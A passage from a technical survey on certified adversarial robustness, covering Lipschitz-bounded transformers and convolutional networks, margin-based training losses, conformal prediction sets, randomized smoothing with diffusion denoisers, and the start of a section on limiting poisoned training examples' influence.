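*The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* replaces the dot product with the negative squared distance between the query and the other token, after multiplying both by the same matrix, so a distant token gets almost no weight. In the example with t = 10, the two outer tokens get weights of about e⁻¹⁰⁰, so moving the first token hardly changes their contribution. If the query and the other token are multiplied by different matrices, the layer is not Lipschitz. According to Luo and colleagues, the layer's bound depends on the number of tokens but not on their size.

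LipsFormer (2023) replaces every part of a vision transformer whose slope has no finite bound. It compares tokens by the angle between them, replaces layer normalisation with subtracting the average and applying a fixed scale, and gives small weights to the corrections in its residual layers. It was designed mainly to make training stable. It does not limit the weight matrices once training has begun, so it cannot guarantee that the slope stays within a bound chosen in advance.

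*Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers* (Furuya, Murari and Schönlieb, 2026) extends the idea behind CPL to attention. Its attention layer subtracts a multiple of the weighted average from the query, so it performs a step of gradient descent on a convex function. If the tokens are bounded and the multiple is small enough, the output is 1-Lipschitz in the query for any number of tokens. The paper also proves the first approximation theorem for transformers with a guaranteed Lipschitz constant, again for a single output. But the constant of 1 applies only when the other tokens stay fixed. An attacker who alters an image changes all its patches at once, and the theory's constant for changes in the other tokens is finite but may be much larger than 1.

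### How far bounded transformers have come

Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) ran the largest test of a fully bounded transformer with attention in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*. They trained language models with 145 million parameters on internet text and limited every weight matrix after each update. To keep the bound from doubling at each layer, their residual layers take a weighted average of (N − 1)/N input and 1/N correction, where N is the number of layers. They also divided the dot products by the dimension of the token vectors instead of its square root, and removed layer normalisation.

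They measured accuracy as the share of next tokens that the model predicted correctly.

| Model | Lipschitz bound | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training recipe | none | 39.4% |
| LipsFormer design | 10^130 | 30.1% |
| Weight norms up to 1 | 10 | 21.2% |
| Weight norms up to 8 | 10^110 | 36.5% |
| Weight norms up to 16 | 10^264 | 39.5% |

The last model trained on four times as much text as the standard one. A bound of 10^264 is useless for certification, since dividing any realistic margin by it gives practically zero. The bound is so large because attention's slope depends on the size of the tokens. Once the weights can enlarge the tokens, each layer's bound includes the largest possible growth in all earlier layers. Actual growth seems far below that worst case, since on a batch of 393,000 tokens the largest value inside the 10^264 model was 160, against 148,480 in the standard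 model. The true Lipschitz constant may therefore be far smaller than the bound, but nobody has a way to prove it.

Limiting the weights kept training stable without the usual normalisation, while the same design without limits diverged. In smaller experiments, the Muon optimiser, whose updates have a fixed spectral norm, reached the same accuracy as AdamW with a smaller bound on the slope. A small transformer trained on Shakespeare's works reached 60% accuracy with a bound below 2, so tight limits can work on easier tasks.

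For image classification, keeping the general layout of a transformer but dropping attention has been more successful. In *LipShiFT*, Menon, Franco and Günnemann (2025) bounded the slope of a vision transformer that uses shifts in place of attention, and reported the best certified results for a transformer-type design at the time. LipNeXt used a similar approach and reached two billion parameters. In late 2026, Brau and colleagues still knew of no transformer with certified radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

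### Memory, speed and ease of use

The constructions differ in how much computation they add to training, whether that extra computation continues after training, and how close they come to orthogonality. The table's entries are for convolutional layers, except for LipNeXt's.

| Construction | Extra work in training | Extra work after training | Spectral norm of each layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parseval penalty | A few matrix products per update | None | Close to 1, possibly above |
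| Spectral normalisation | Power iteration | None | 1, with smaller singular values left to shrink |
| AOL | Overlaps between columns | None | At most 1, nearly orthogonal once trained |
| Cayley, block reflector | Fourier transforms, and a matrix inverse for each frequency | Fourier transforms | Exactly 1, orthogonal |
| SOC | A series of convolutions | The same series for every input | 1, up to the error from cutting the series short |
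| CPL, SLL | A second convolution, plus a norm (CPL) or row sums (SLL) | The second convolution | At most 1 for the whole layer |
| LipNeXt | Up to five matrix products per update, and singular values once per epoch | None | 1, up to rounding |

AOL is probably the easiest to add to an existing design, since it works with any linear layer, loss and optimiser. Among the convolutional designs, the residual layers seem to perform best for the computing resources they use, based on a 2024 comparison by Prach, Brau and others that Murari and colleagues cite. Brau and colleagues themselves do not pick a single best design, because the choice depends on the available memory, the network and the radius one wants to certify.

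That comparison predates LipNeXt, which is the fastest network for its size. On one machine with eight H100 graphics cards, a LipNeXt with a billion parameters took 8.9 minutes for a pass through ImageNet. BRONet, a block-reflector network with 86 million parameters, took 10.5 minutes, and LiResNet, a residual network with 51 million parameters that uses power iteration, took 5.3 minutes.

Much of LipNeXt's speed comes from training reliably in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format that modern graphics cards process very quickly. LiResNet occasionally overflowed in that format and had to use 32 bits, while BRONet's Fourier transforms need complex numbers, which current software handles less efficiently. However, LipNeXt requires a special optimiser, square weight matrices and a network designed around shifts, so using it means replacing an existing architecture rather than adding a layer to it.

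## Training bounded networks for wide margins

A bound on the slope makes every certificate valid, but the certified radius also depends on the margin. Brau and colleagues warn that a 1-Lipschitz network trained without regard to its margins has certified radii that are correct but close to zero. The training loss therefore has to widen the margins, but it cannot widen them all without limit, so the choice of loss determines which images get the available margin. If two images of different classes are a distance of 1 apart, their certified radii can add up to at most 1, because otherwise some point between them would be certified as both classes.

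### Two losses applied to one image

To certify a radius of ε, a network needs a margin greater than √2 × L × ε. Most papers report results at 36/255, 72/255 and 108/255, which are about 0.14, 0.28 and 0.42. With L = 1, these radii require margins of about 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. The hinge loss for a bounded network is simply the shortfall,

[√2 × L × ε − margin]₊.

Suppose a 1-Lipschitz network gives a picture of a cat the scores 0.9 for cat, 0.8 for dog and 0.4 for bird, and the target radius is 72/255. The margin is 0.1, the certified radius is 0.07 and the hinge loss is 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3. Raising the cat score or lowering the dog score reduces the loss, while the bird score has no effect. If further training brings the scores to 1.1, 0.6 and 0.4, the margin becomes 0.5, the certified radius 0.35 and the loss zero, so this picture no longer affects the weights.

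Prach and Lampert trained their AOL networks with a smoother loss. It subtracts an offset from the correct class's score and divides all the scores by a temperature t. It then computes the cross-entropy and multiplies the result by t. A typical offset is √2 × L × ε, or 0.4 here. With t = 0.1, the first set of scores becomes 5, 8 and 4. The probability of cat is then 0.047, and the loss is 0.1 × −ln(0.047) ≈ 0.31, almost the same as the hinge loss. The second set becomes 7, 6 and 4, which gives cat a probability of 0.71 and a loss of 0.03. Because this loss is not zero, training continues to widen the margin slightly.

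The derivative of the loss with respect to the cat score measures how strongly the picture influences training at each stage.

| Loss | Margin 0.1, not yet certified at 72/255 | Margin 0.5, certified |
|---|---|---|
| Hinge | 1 | 0 |
| Offset 0.4, temperature 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.29 |
| Offset 0.4, temperature 1 | 0.69 | 0.62 |
| Ordinary cross-entropy | 0.60 | 0.52 |

The scores of a bounded network lie close together, so ordinary cross-entropy hardly distinguishes between images that fall short of the target margin and images that already meet it. A low temperature concentrates training on the images that fall short. A high temperature keeps widening margins that are already sufficient, which fits Brau and colleagues' observation that higher temperatures increase certified robust accuracy (CRA) at large radii and reduce clean accuracy.

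Ordinary cross-entropy can do better than Brau and colleagues' warning suggests. In *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2025) used it to train a small orthogonal network on CIFAR-10 and reached a CRA of 62.1% at radius 36/255 and 29.2% at 108/255. A loss designed for margins raised these figures modestly, to 63.4% and 32.6%, with the larger gain at the larger radius. Clean accuracy fell from 77.5% to 76.9%.

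### A class for inputs without a certificate

*Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (Leino, Wang and Fredrikson, 2021) introduced GloRo, which makes the certificate part of the network's output. GloRo adds an extra class, ⊥, whose score is the highest that any other class could reach, relative to the predicted class, after an input change of size ε. In a 1-Lipschitz network, this is the runner-up's score plus √2 × ε. For the cat picture, the ⊥ score is at first 0.8 + 0.4 = 1.2, which exceeds the "cat" score of 0.9, so the network abstains. After further training, the ⊥ score is 0.6 + 0.4 = 1.0, which is less than the "cat" score of 1.1, so the network outputs "cat" as a certified answer.

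Training applies ordinary cross-entropy to all the classes, including ⊥. Since ⊥ is never the correct label, an image incurs a high loss if the network misclassifies it or cannot certify it. GloRo networks compute a bound on their slope from their current weights instead of fixing the slope at 1, so training can lower the score of ⊥ by flattening the network as well as by widening the margin.

Leino and colleagues also address Hein and Andriushchenko's objection that a global Lipschitz constant is too pessimistic. They prove that if a classifier certifies a finite set of inputs using local slopes, another classifier makes the same predictions on those inputs and certifies all of them using its global constant. To prove this, they construct a score that grows in proportion to the distance from the nearest boundary between differently labelled inputs, so it has the same slope everywhere. The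 proof does not show whether training can find such a classifier.

### An offset for every rival

The score of ⊥ depends only on the closest rival, which can change during training. In *Unlocking Deterministic Robustness Certification on ImageNet*, Hu, Zou and colleagues (2023) found that during the first 100 epochs on Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes, more than 30% of images had a different closest rival from one epoch to the next, compared with about 10% on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes. Lowering the score of one rival at a time can let another's rise, so one epoch may undo part of the previous epoch's progress.

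Their EMMA loss (efficient margin maximization) adds an offset to every rival's score before computing the cross-entropy. The offset is the rival's current distance behind the correct class, limited to the range from zero to the margin needed for ε. In the first version of the cat picture, dog is 0.1 behind, so its score rises from 0.8 to 0.9. Bird is 0.5 behind, but the margin limits its offset to 0.4, so its score rises from 0.4 to 0.8. The probabilities of dog and bird are then 0.34 and 0.31, so both affect training, whereas the hinge loss ignores bird.

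A rival class that scores higher than the correct class gets no offset, so training works first on correcting the prediction and only then on widening the margin. The software must treat the offsets as constants when it computes derivatives. Otherwise, adding dog's distance behind cat to dog's score would always give cat's score, and dog's own score would cancel out.

The benefit of EMMA increased with the number of classes. Replacing a refined version of GloRo's loss with EMMA in the same LiResNet raised CRA at 36/255 from 66.2% to 66.3% on CIFAR-10 and from 28.8% to 30.3% on Tiny-ImageNet.

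### Reducing the weight of wide margins

Some earlier bounded networks used cross-entropy with a reward proportional to the margin. Lai and colleagues found that no training image had a margin above 2, even when they increased the reward. They argue that a bounded network has too little capacity to give every image a large margin, and that the reward wastes some of this capacity on images that are already safe.

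The logit-annealing loss used to train BRONet takes the loss with an offset and a temperature and multiplies it by (1 − p)^β, where p is the resulting probability of the correct class. BRONet uses an offset of 2, a temperature of 0.75 and a β of 5. For the cat picture with a margin of 0.1, p is 0.05 and the factor is 0.78. If the score for cat were 1.5 higher than both other scores, p would be 0.20 and the factor would be 0.32.

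On CIFAR-100, the median certified radius was 0.258 with ordinary cross-entropy, 0.275 with the margin reward and 0.284 with logit annealing. But the annealing factor, β, may contribute little. Varying it from 1 to 7 changed CRA at 36/255 by less than 0.3 points, and at 108/255 the weakest annealing did best, with 17.2% against 16.1% for the strongest. The offset and temperature probably account for most of the gain. In the full-size BRONet, the logit annealing loss increased CRA at 108/255 by 2.1 points on ImageNet but reduced it by 0.5 points on CIFAR-10.

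### Certifying a prediction at test time

Once the network is trained, certification takes four steps:

1. Compute L from the weights, once for all inputs. In a 1-Lipschitz network it is 1 by construction.
2. Run the input through the network once.
3. Subtract the second-highest score from the highest.
4. Divide the result by √2 × L to get the certified radius.

The scores 1.1, 0.6 and 0.4 give a radius of 0.5/1.414 = 0.354, so the prediction is certified at 72/255 but not at 108/255. The procedure doesn't require an attack, random sampling or the correct label. A system that uses the classifier can report the radius along with the class, or refuse to answer when the radius is too small. In their 2023 work, Hu and colleagues certified all 50,000 ImageNet validation images in less than a minute.

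The proof behind the certificate assumes exact arithmetic, but computers round their results. In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Murray (2026) points out that a network running with rounded numbers isn't strictly a Lipschitz function. His method keeps the Lipschitz constant of the exact network and separately bounds how much rounding could change the scores for any input within the perturbation limit. He tested it on networks of dense layers. Rounding also matters for LipNeXt, which trains in a 16-bit format.

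### Published results

The table gives CIFAR-10 results for each network, trained with its own recipe. For the last two rows, the training set also included images made by a generative model.

| Network | Parameters | Clean accuracy | CRA at 36/255 | CRA at 72/255 | CRA at 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AOL | 136 million | 71.6% | 64.0% | 56.4% | 49.0% |
| SLL | 236 million | 73.3% | 64.8% | 55.7% | 47.1% |
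| BRONet | 68 million | 81.6% | 70.6% | 57.2% | 42.5% |
| LipNeXt, narrower | 64 million | 81.5% | 71.2% | 59.2% | 45.9% |
| LipNeXt, wider | 256 million | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |
| BRONet, generated images | 68 million | 87.2% | 78.3% | 67.4% | 54.5% |
| LipNeXt, generated images | 512 million | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |

On ImageNet, Hu and colleagues trained separate LipNeXt models for a small and a large radius.

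| Network | Test radius | Clean accuracy | CRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 36/255 | 45.6% | 35.0% |
| BRONet | 36/255 | 49.3% | 37.6% |
| BRONet, generated images | 36/255 | 52.3% | 40.7% |
| LipNeXt, 2 billion parameters | 36/255 | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| LiResNet | 1 | 18.8% | 14.2% |
| LipNeXt, 2 billion parameters | 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% |

LipNeXt's results, from January 2026, still appear to be the best for bounded networks. Brau and colleagues' October 2026 tutorial includes no newer construction.

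CRA can be far below the accuracy measured under attack. For a medium-sized BRONet on CIFAR-10, Lai and colleagues measured a CRA of 69.9% at 36/255 and an accuracy of 76.1% under AutoAttack. At 108/255, the figures were 40.4% and 62.6%. This 22-point gap probably includes some images on which the network is robust but the certificate is too weak to prove it.

### Choosing the radius before training

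Among the CIFAR-10 networks trained without generated images, none is best at every radius. AOL has the lowest clean accuracy but the highest CRA at 108/255, where it certifies 68% of its correct predictions, compared with 51% for the wider LipNeXt. Similarly, the wider LipNeXt does better than the narrower one on clean images and at 36/255, but worse at the two larger radii.

This trade-off seems to depend more on how a network is trained than on its layer type. Lai and colleagues put several layer types into the LiResNet design and trained them all with logit annealing and generated images. SLL had beaten the original LiResNet by about four points at 108/255 when each used its own recipe, but in this comparison it was about one point behind. The networks differed in size, training data and loss, so the evidence is suggestive at best. The comparison also did not include AOL.

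Hu and colleagues trained their ImageNet models with a radius that rose to 1.5 times the test radius. The two-billion-parameter model trained for a radius of 1 had a clean accuracy 16 points lower than the one trained for 36/255. Someone who needs only the smaller radius would lose those 16 points without any benefit. Rescaling a finished network's scores doesn't change its certified radii, so the target radius has to be chosen before training, based on the size of the changes the classifier must withstand.

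### Larger networks and generated images

Making bounded networks larger used to help very little. In the 2023 experiments, the CRA of an ordinary convolutional network with a GloRo-style bound fell from 64.0% to 59.2% on CIFAR-10 when its depth increased from 6 to 12 blocks, and the network failed to train at 18 blocks. LiResNet, whose residual layers allow a tighter bound, improved slightly with each increase in depth, from 65.5% to 66.6%.

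LipNeXt gains more from size. Hu and colleagues measured CRA at a radius of 1 on a 400-class subset of ImageNet. With 32 layers, widening the network from 1,024 to 4,096 channels increased CRA from 22.9% to 30.0%. With 2,048 channels, going from 8 to 64 layers increased it from 22.4% to 26.9%, but 128 layers brought no further gain. Among models with a billion parameters, 32 layers worked best.

On the much smaller CIFAR-10, enlarging LipNeXt further increased clean accuracy but reduced CRA. Hu and colleagues attribute this to robust overfitting, in which a network learns wide margins on its training images that don't carry over to new ones. Training with generated images largely solved the problem, raising the CRA of the 256-million-parameter model at 108/255 from 43.3% to 54.9%. Doubling the model's size then increased clean accuracy from 88.2% to 92.7%, but added less than one point of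 CRA at 72/255 and at 108/255.

Four million generated images gave BRONet a similar gain, raising its CRA at 108/255 by 12 points. On ImageNet, two million generated images added only about three points at 36/255, but BRONet still came within half a point of a LipNeXt model that had more than twenty times as many parameters and used no generated images. At least at this radius, more data can therefore make up for a much smaller model.

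### How visible the certified changes are

All these radii are L2 distances, with pixel values between 0 and 1. A change of 36/255, spread evenly over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, moves each value by about 0.65 of a step on the 256-level brightness scale. A change of 108/255 moves each by about two steps, which is still very hard to see. A 224-by-224-pixel ImageNet image has 150,528 values, so a change of 1 spread evenly moves each by only two-thirds of a step.

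With a radius of 1, an attacker can also concentrate the change on one colour value of one pixel, moving it from its minimum to its maximum. Turning a black pixel white changes three colour values and has an L2 size of 1.73, which is larger than every radius in the tables.

Attacks limited in L-infinity are often much larger in L2. Changing every value in an ImageNet picture by 4/255, the limit in the earlier gradient-penalty experiments, gives an L2 distance of about 6.1, which is 43 times the radius of 36/255. BRONet has some resistance to L-infinity attacks, although its training doesn't target them. On CIFAR-10, its accuracy under AutoAttack was 68.8% at 2/255 but only 21.0% at 8/255.

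### Certified sets of labels

A bounded slope can also protect a classifier that returns a set of possible labels. Conformal prediction builds this set to contain the correct label with a chosen probability, such as 90%, on average over inputs. It gives each label a nonconformity score, which is higher when the label fits the input worse. It then uses held-out images with known labels to choose a threshold that about 90% of the correct labels score below, and returns every label that scores below it. An attacker who can alter the input may push the correct label's score above the threshold, which breaks the guarantee.

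Massena, Andéol and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Robust Conformal Prediction via Lipschitz-Bounded Networks*, restore the guarantee by enlarging the set. They compute the nonconformity score as

1 − sigmoid((F_y(x) − b) / T),

where F_y(x) is the network's score for label y, b and T are constants, and the sigmoid is an S-shaped function with values between 0 and 1. The sigmoid's steepest slope is 1/4, so in a 1-Lipschitz network a change of size ε can move the nonconformity score by at most ε/(4T). The method subtracts this amount from every label's nonconformity score before comparing it with the threshold. With T = 0.5 and ε = 0.02, the allowance is 0.01, so a label with a nonconformity score of 0.805 would enter the set even if the threshold were 0.80.

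On ImageNet, with ε = 0.02 and a target of 90%, the sets contained 111 of the 1,000 labels on average and included the correct one for 97.4% of images. Each image took 0.012 seconds. CAS, a competing method that averages over 1,024 noisy copies of each image, took 7.92 seconds and returned all 1,000 labels for every image, which meets the target but doesn't narrow down the label. CAS might have produced smaller sets with more noisy copies, but it would have taken even longer. A set of 111 labels is still too large for many purposes, and the radius of 0.02 is only a seventh of 36/255.

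Massena and colleagues offer an alternative for users who need small sets. They keep the classifier's ordinary conformal sets and use a separate batch of labelled images to compute a lower limit on how often those sets would still contain the correct label under attack. This limit holds with high probability for all perturbation sizes at once, so the user doesn't have to choose ε in advance.

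## Bounding the slope of an existing classifier by averaging over noise

A 1-Lipschitz network has to be designed and trained around its slope limit, so this approach doesn't work for a classifier that already exists. Randomized smoothing can certify an existing classifier using only its predicted classes. It adds random noise to the input many times, runs the classifier on each noisy copy, and predicts the most common class. The classifier itself may be as steep as before, but the share of noisy copies assigned to each class changes only gradually as the input moves, because two nearby inputs produce almost the same distribution of noisy copies.

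### From votes to a radius

The noise is Gaussian, with standard deviation σ, and independent for every feature. Let p_A be the probability that the original classifier, called the base classifier, gives the most common answer on a noisy copy, and let p_B be the same probability for the runner-up. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that the winner of the vote cannot change within an L2 distance of

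R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is −1.28. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the radius is 0.25 × 2.56 = 0.64.

Nobody can compute these probabilities exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate them:

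1. Classify 100 noisy copies and note the most common class.
2. Classify 100,000 fresh copies and count the votes for that class.
3. Use the count to compute a lower limit on p_A that has at most a probability α, usually 0.001, of being too high.
4. If the limit is above 1/2, return the class and the radius σ × Φ⁻¹(limit). Otherwise, abstain.

The last step uses the worst case, in which all the other votes go to one rival, so p_B = 1 − p_A. If the class gets 90,000 of the 100,000 votes, the lower limit is about 0.897, and the radius falls from 0.64 to 0.63.

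Even a unanimous vote doesn't prove that p_A is 1. With α = 0.001, the lower limit on p_A after 100,000 unanimous votes is 0.001^(1/100,000), or about 0.99993, so the radius cannot exceed about 3.8σ, or 1.9 for σ = 0.5. This maximum rises slowly with the number of votes. It is about 3.2σ for 10,000 votes, and reaching 4σ takes more than 200,000.

### Why this is a bound on a slope

Cohen and colleagues derived the radius from a theorem about statistical tests. *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) gives a second proof, which shows that smoothing is a Lipschitz method like the others. Let p(x) be the probability that the base classifier returns a given class on a noisy copy of x. Then Φ⁻¹(p(x)) has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/σ for any base classifier.

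The radius follows if we treat Φ⁻¹(p(x)) as the class's score. When the input moves by δ, the winner's score can fall by at most ‖δ‖/σ and the runner-up's can rise by the same amount. The margin therefore shrinks by at most 2‖δ‖/σ, and dividing the margin by 2/σ gives R. (The factor is 2 instead of √2 because the limit applies to each score separately, not to the whole list of scores.)

The proof has four steps:

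1. Let h be 1 wherever the base classifier returns the class and 0 elsewhere, so that p(x) is the average of h(x + σZ), where Z is standard Gaussian noise. Moving x shifts the bell curve, which is smooth even though h jumps. The slope of p in a direction u of length 1 is the average of h(x + σZ) × (Z·u), divided by σ.
2. Find the h that makes this slope largest for a given value of p. It must equal 1 exactly where Z·u is largest, since any other h could be improved by moving some of its votes to where Z·u is larger. So the worst base classifier is a linear one, with its boundary at right angles to u.
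3. For that classifier, the slope of p is φ(Φ⁻¹(p))/σ, where φ is the height of the bell curve.
4. The slope of Φ⁻¹ at p is 1/φ(Φ⁻¹(p)). Multiplying the two slopes leaves 1/σ.

With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, the bell curve's height is 0.176. Dividing by σ shows that the vote share p can change by at most 0.35 per unit of distance. The slope of Φ⁻¹ at p = 0.9 is 5.7, so Φ⁻¹(p) can change by at most about 0.35 × 5.7 = 2 per unit of distance, which is 1/σ.

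The transformation matters because vote shares change more slowly as they approach 0 or 1. Salman and colleagues also prove that the slope of p itself is at most about 0.8/σ, but using this constant limit in the first example would certify a radius of only 0.25 instead of 0.64. The radius certified this way could never exceed 0.63σ, no matter how one-sided the vote.

For any perturbation larger than R, Cohen and colleagues construct a base classifier with the same vote shares, p_A and p_B, whose smoothed prediction changes, so the radius cannot be improved without knowing more than the vote shares.

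### The base classifier must cope with noise

The theorem holds for any base classifier, but it certifies nothing if the votes are spread across many classes. On an ImageNet picture, noise with σ = 0.5 has an L2 size of about 194, roughly 300 times the radius of 0.64. Ordinary networks are not trained on such noisy images, so Cohen and colleagues trained their base classifier on them. They certified 49% of ImageNet test images at a radius of 0.5 and 37% at a radius of 1. Salman and colleagues trained on images perturbed to attack the smoothed classifier, and certified 56% at a radius of 0.5.

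Training with noise is much older than smoothing and is closely related to the gradient penalty. In the one-weight model with output wx, averaging the loss ½(w(x + η) − y)² over noise η with standard deviation σ gives

½(wx − y)² + ½σ²w².

Since w is the gradient of the output with respect to the input, the noise adds a squared-gradient penalty. With w = 2 and σ = 0.5, the penalty is 0.5. Christopher Bishop showed in 1995 that, to leading order, noise also adds such a penalty when neural networks are trained on squared error, equal to σ²/2 times the squared L2 norm of the output's input gradient. Another term multiplies the error by the curvature, but it averages out once the network's output is close to the average correct answer.

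Like the gradient penalty, training with noise does not by itself certify a network. The approximation also holds only for small noise, and 0.5 per pixel is too large. A noise-trained network can be certified only when its output is decided by a vote over its predictions on noisy copies of the input.

### Removing the noise first

A classifier that nobody can retrain needs a denoiser in front of it. The theorem still applies, because the denoiser and the classifier together count as the base classifier. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, used a diffusion model, an image generator that has learned to recover pictures from versions with varying amounts of noise. During training, such a model receives √α times the image plus √(1 − α) times standard noise. To use it for smoothing, they

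- choose the α for which (1 − α)/α = σ², which is 0.8 when σ = 0.5
- multiply the noisy image by √α
- run the denoiser once
- classify the result.

Diffusion models normally generate pictures over many steps, but here a single step gave better accuracy. Each extra step introduces fresh noise, and the model then adds details that were not in the original. Carlini and colleagues used both models off the shelf and certified 54.3% of ImageNet images at a radius of 1, with a clean accuracy of 77.1%.

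Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, improved on this by fine-tuning the classifier. The denoised image equals the original plus σ times the error in the denoiser's noise estimate. They adjusted the noise by a gradient step that raises the classifier's loss, denoised the image, and trained on the result. This method certified 64% of images at a radius of 1, compared with 59% for fine-tuning on random noise and 54% for the unmodified classifier. But they certified only 100 ImageNet images, so the lead over fine-tuning on random noise is five images.

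Lei, Berner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising*, replaced the denoiser and the classifier with one specially trained network. That gives up the advantage of using an existing model, but it saves a great deal of time. They compared the methods on one A800 graphics card:

| Method on ImageNet | Noisy copies | Time per image | Certified at radius 1 |
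|---|---|---|---|
| Network trained on noisy images | 100,000 | 1 min 20 s | 37.0% |
| Diffusion denoiser, one step | 10,000 | 3 min 52 s | 41.4% |
| DensePure (several denoising steps, repeated five times) | 10,000 | 52 min 20 s | 38.4% |
| Single network, smaller | 10,000 | 6 s | 45.2% |
| Single network, larger | 100,000 | 1 min 41 s | 51.2% |

The one-step denoiser scores well below Carlini and colleagues' 54.3%, probably because Lei and colleagues paired it with a smaller classifier, with 81% clean accuracy instead of 89%. The choice of classifier can apparently affect the score as much as the smoothing method does.

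### Choosing the noise level

More noise raises the ceiling on the radius but makes the images harder to recognise. Carlini and colleagues' ImageNet results show both effects:

| σ | No perturbation | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1 | Radius 1.5 | Radius 2 | Radius 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 82.8% | 71.1% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 77.1% | 67.8% | 54.3% | 38.1% | 0% | 0% |
| 1.0 | 60.0% | 50.0% | 42.0% | 35.5% | 29.5% | 13.1% |

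The zeros appear because, with 10,000 votes, the certified radius can be at most 3.2σ, which is 0.8 in the first row and 1.6 in the second. Changing σ does not require training a new denoiser, whereas a bounded network has to be retrained for a different radius.

The best σ also differs from image to image. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) chooses it separately for each input. An attacker might then alter the input to make the system pick a different σ, so the choice must also be certified. One smoothed classifier selects σ from a short list, and a second classifies the image with that σ. The final radius is the smaller of the two certified radii, and the two failure probabilities add up.

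The dual method takes about 60% more time, and its main benefit is that it works over a wider range of radii. On ImageNet, a fixed σ of 0.5 certified more images at every radius tested up to 1.5 (52.4% against 48.0% at a radius of 1), but it certified none at 2, where the dual method certified 17.0%. If the radius is known in advance, a single σ chosen to suit it is probably better.

### Comparison with bounded networks

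At a radius of 1 on ImageNet, smoothing methods from 2022 to 2025 certified 48% to 64%, far above the 22.4% of the two-billion-parameter LipNeXt. Part of the lead comes from extra data, since Carlini and colleagues' classifiers were first trained on larger image collections. But extra data cannot explain all of it, because on CIFAR-10 they certified 63.8% at a radius of 0.5 using a denoiser and a fine-tuned classifier that had both seen only CIFAR-10 images. LipNeXt, even with generated training images, certified 55.8% at the smaller radius of 108/255. Smoothing avoids the fitting difficulties of 1-Lipschitz networks because it leaves the base network's layers unrestricted.

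Averaging over noise takes a lot of computation. *RRISE* (2026) puts the time to certify ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, with 100,000 noisy copies each, at over 1,500 GPU-hours. A bounded network takes under a minute because it needs only one pass per image. Predicting a class without certifying a radius is much faster. Cohen and colleagues needed 0.15 seconds for a vote of 100 copies, though the vote was too close to yield a prediction on 12% of images. With 10,000 copies, that share fell to 1%.

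The guarantee is also weaker. With α = 0.001, up to 50 of 50,000 radii could be expected to be wrong, whereas a bounded network's certificate does not depend on chance. This is the easier problem to fix, because lowering α to one in a million only reduces the largest radius that 100,000 votes can certify from 3.8σ to 3.6σ.

A subtler weakness is that the certificate describes an ideal vote with infinitely many copies. Cohen and colleagues point out that an attacker who stays within the radius can reduce the winning class's share to just over half. That class would still win the ideal vote, but a vote with finitely many copies would often be too close to decide, so the attacker could make the system abstain.

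Two papers from 2026 propose ways to avoid most of the sampling. *RRISE* trains a second network to predict the vote shares and uses conformal calibration to turn its predictions into radii. As with conformal label sets, such a guarantee normally holds on average over inputs, not for each image. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* calculates how noise passes through a linear approximation of the network, and reports a speed-up of nearly ten times. It also reports certifying 81.0% of CIFAR-10 images at an L1 radius of 3, compared with 29.2% for the best earlier method it lists. A jump this large calls for caution, because the radii are estimates rather than certificates unless the method bounds the error of its linear approximation.

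### The limit for L-infinity perturbations

For an image with d pixel values, an L2 radius of R covers L-infinity changes of up to R/√d. Cohen and colleagues proved that, with Gaussian noise, the vote shares certify an L2 ball and nothing beyond it, so this bound is the best possible. A radius of 1 covers changes of 4.6/255 per value on a CIFAR-10 image but only 0.66/255 on an ImageNet image. Withstanding changes of 4/255 per value on ImageNet takes an L2 radius of 6.1, which would require σ to be at least 1.6 even if all 100,000 votes agreed. At σ = 1, Carlini and colleagues already certified only 13.1% of images at a radius of 3.

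Cohen and colleagues suspected that other kinds of noise might suit other norms, but impossibility proofs from 2020 largely ruled this out for L-infinity. If the noise is independent for each pixel, the largest certifiable change relative to the size of the noise still shrinks in proportion to 1/√d.

Higher resolution can offset the loss if it adds no detail that the classifier needs. Averaging 4-by-4 blocks of a 224-by-224 picture gives a 56-by-56 picture with a quarter of the noise, so a classifier can tolerate four times the σ on the larger picture. This cancels the fourfold increase in √d, so the L-infinity radius stays the same as the resolution rises. The radius is still small for any σ at which current classifiers work well.

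## Limiting the influence of a few anomalous training points

The certificates described so far treat the classifier's weights as fixed. Someone who can add training examples can change those weights, and a certificate computed afterwards holds for the corrupted classifier just as it would for a clean one. Protecting the training process requires limiting the parameter gradient that each example contributes.

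### How hard one example can pull

For a linear classifier with score w·x, an example's parameter gradient is the slope of the loss with respect to the score, multiplied by the feature list x. The slope of the hinge loss never exceeds 1 in absolute value, but the loss doesn't limit the length of x. Suppose a spam filter counts words, and an ordinary email's feature list has an L2 length of about 20. An email that repeats one word 1,000 times has a length of at least 1,000, so its gradient can change the weights 50 times as much as an ordinary email's.

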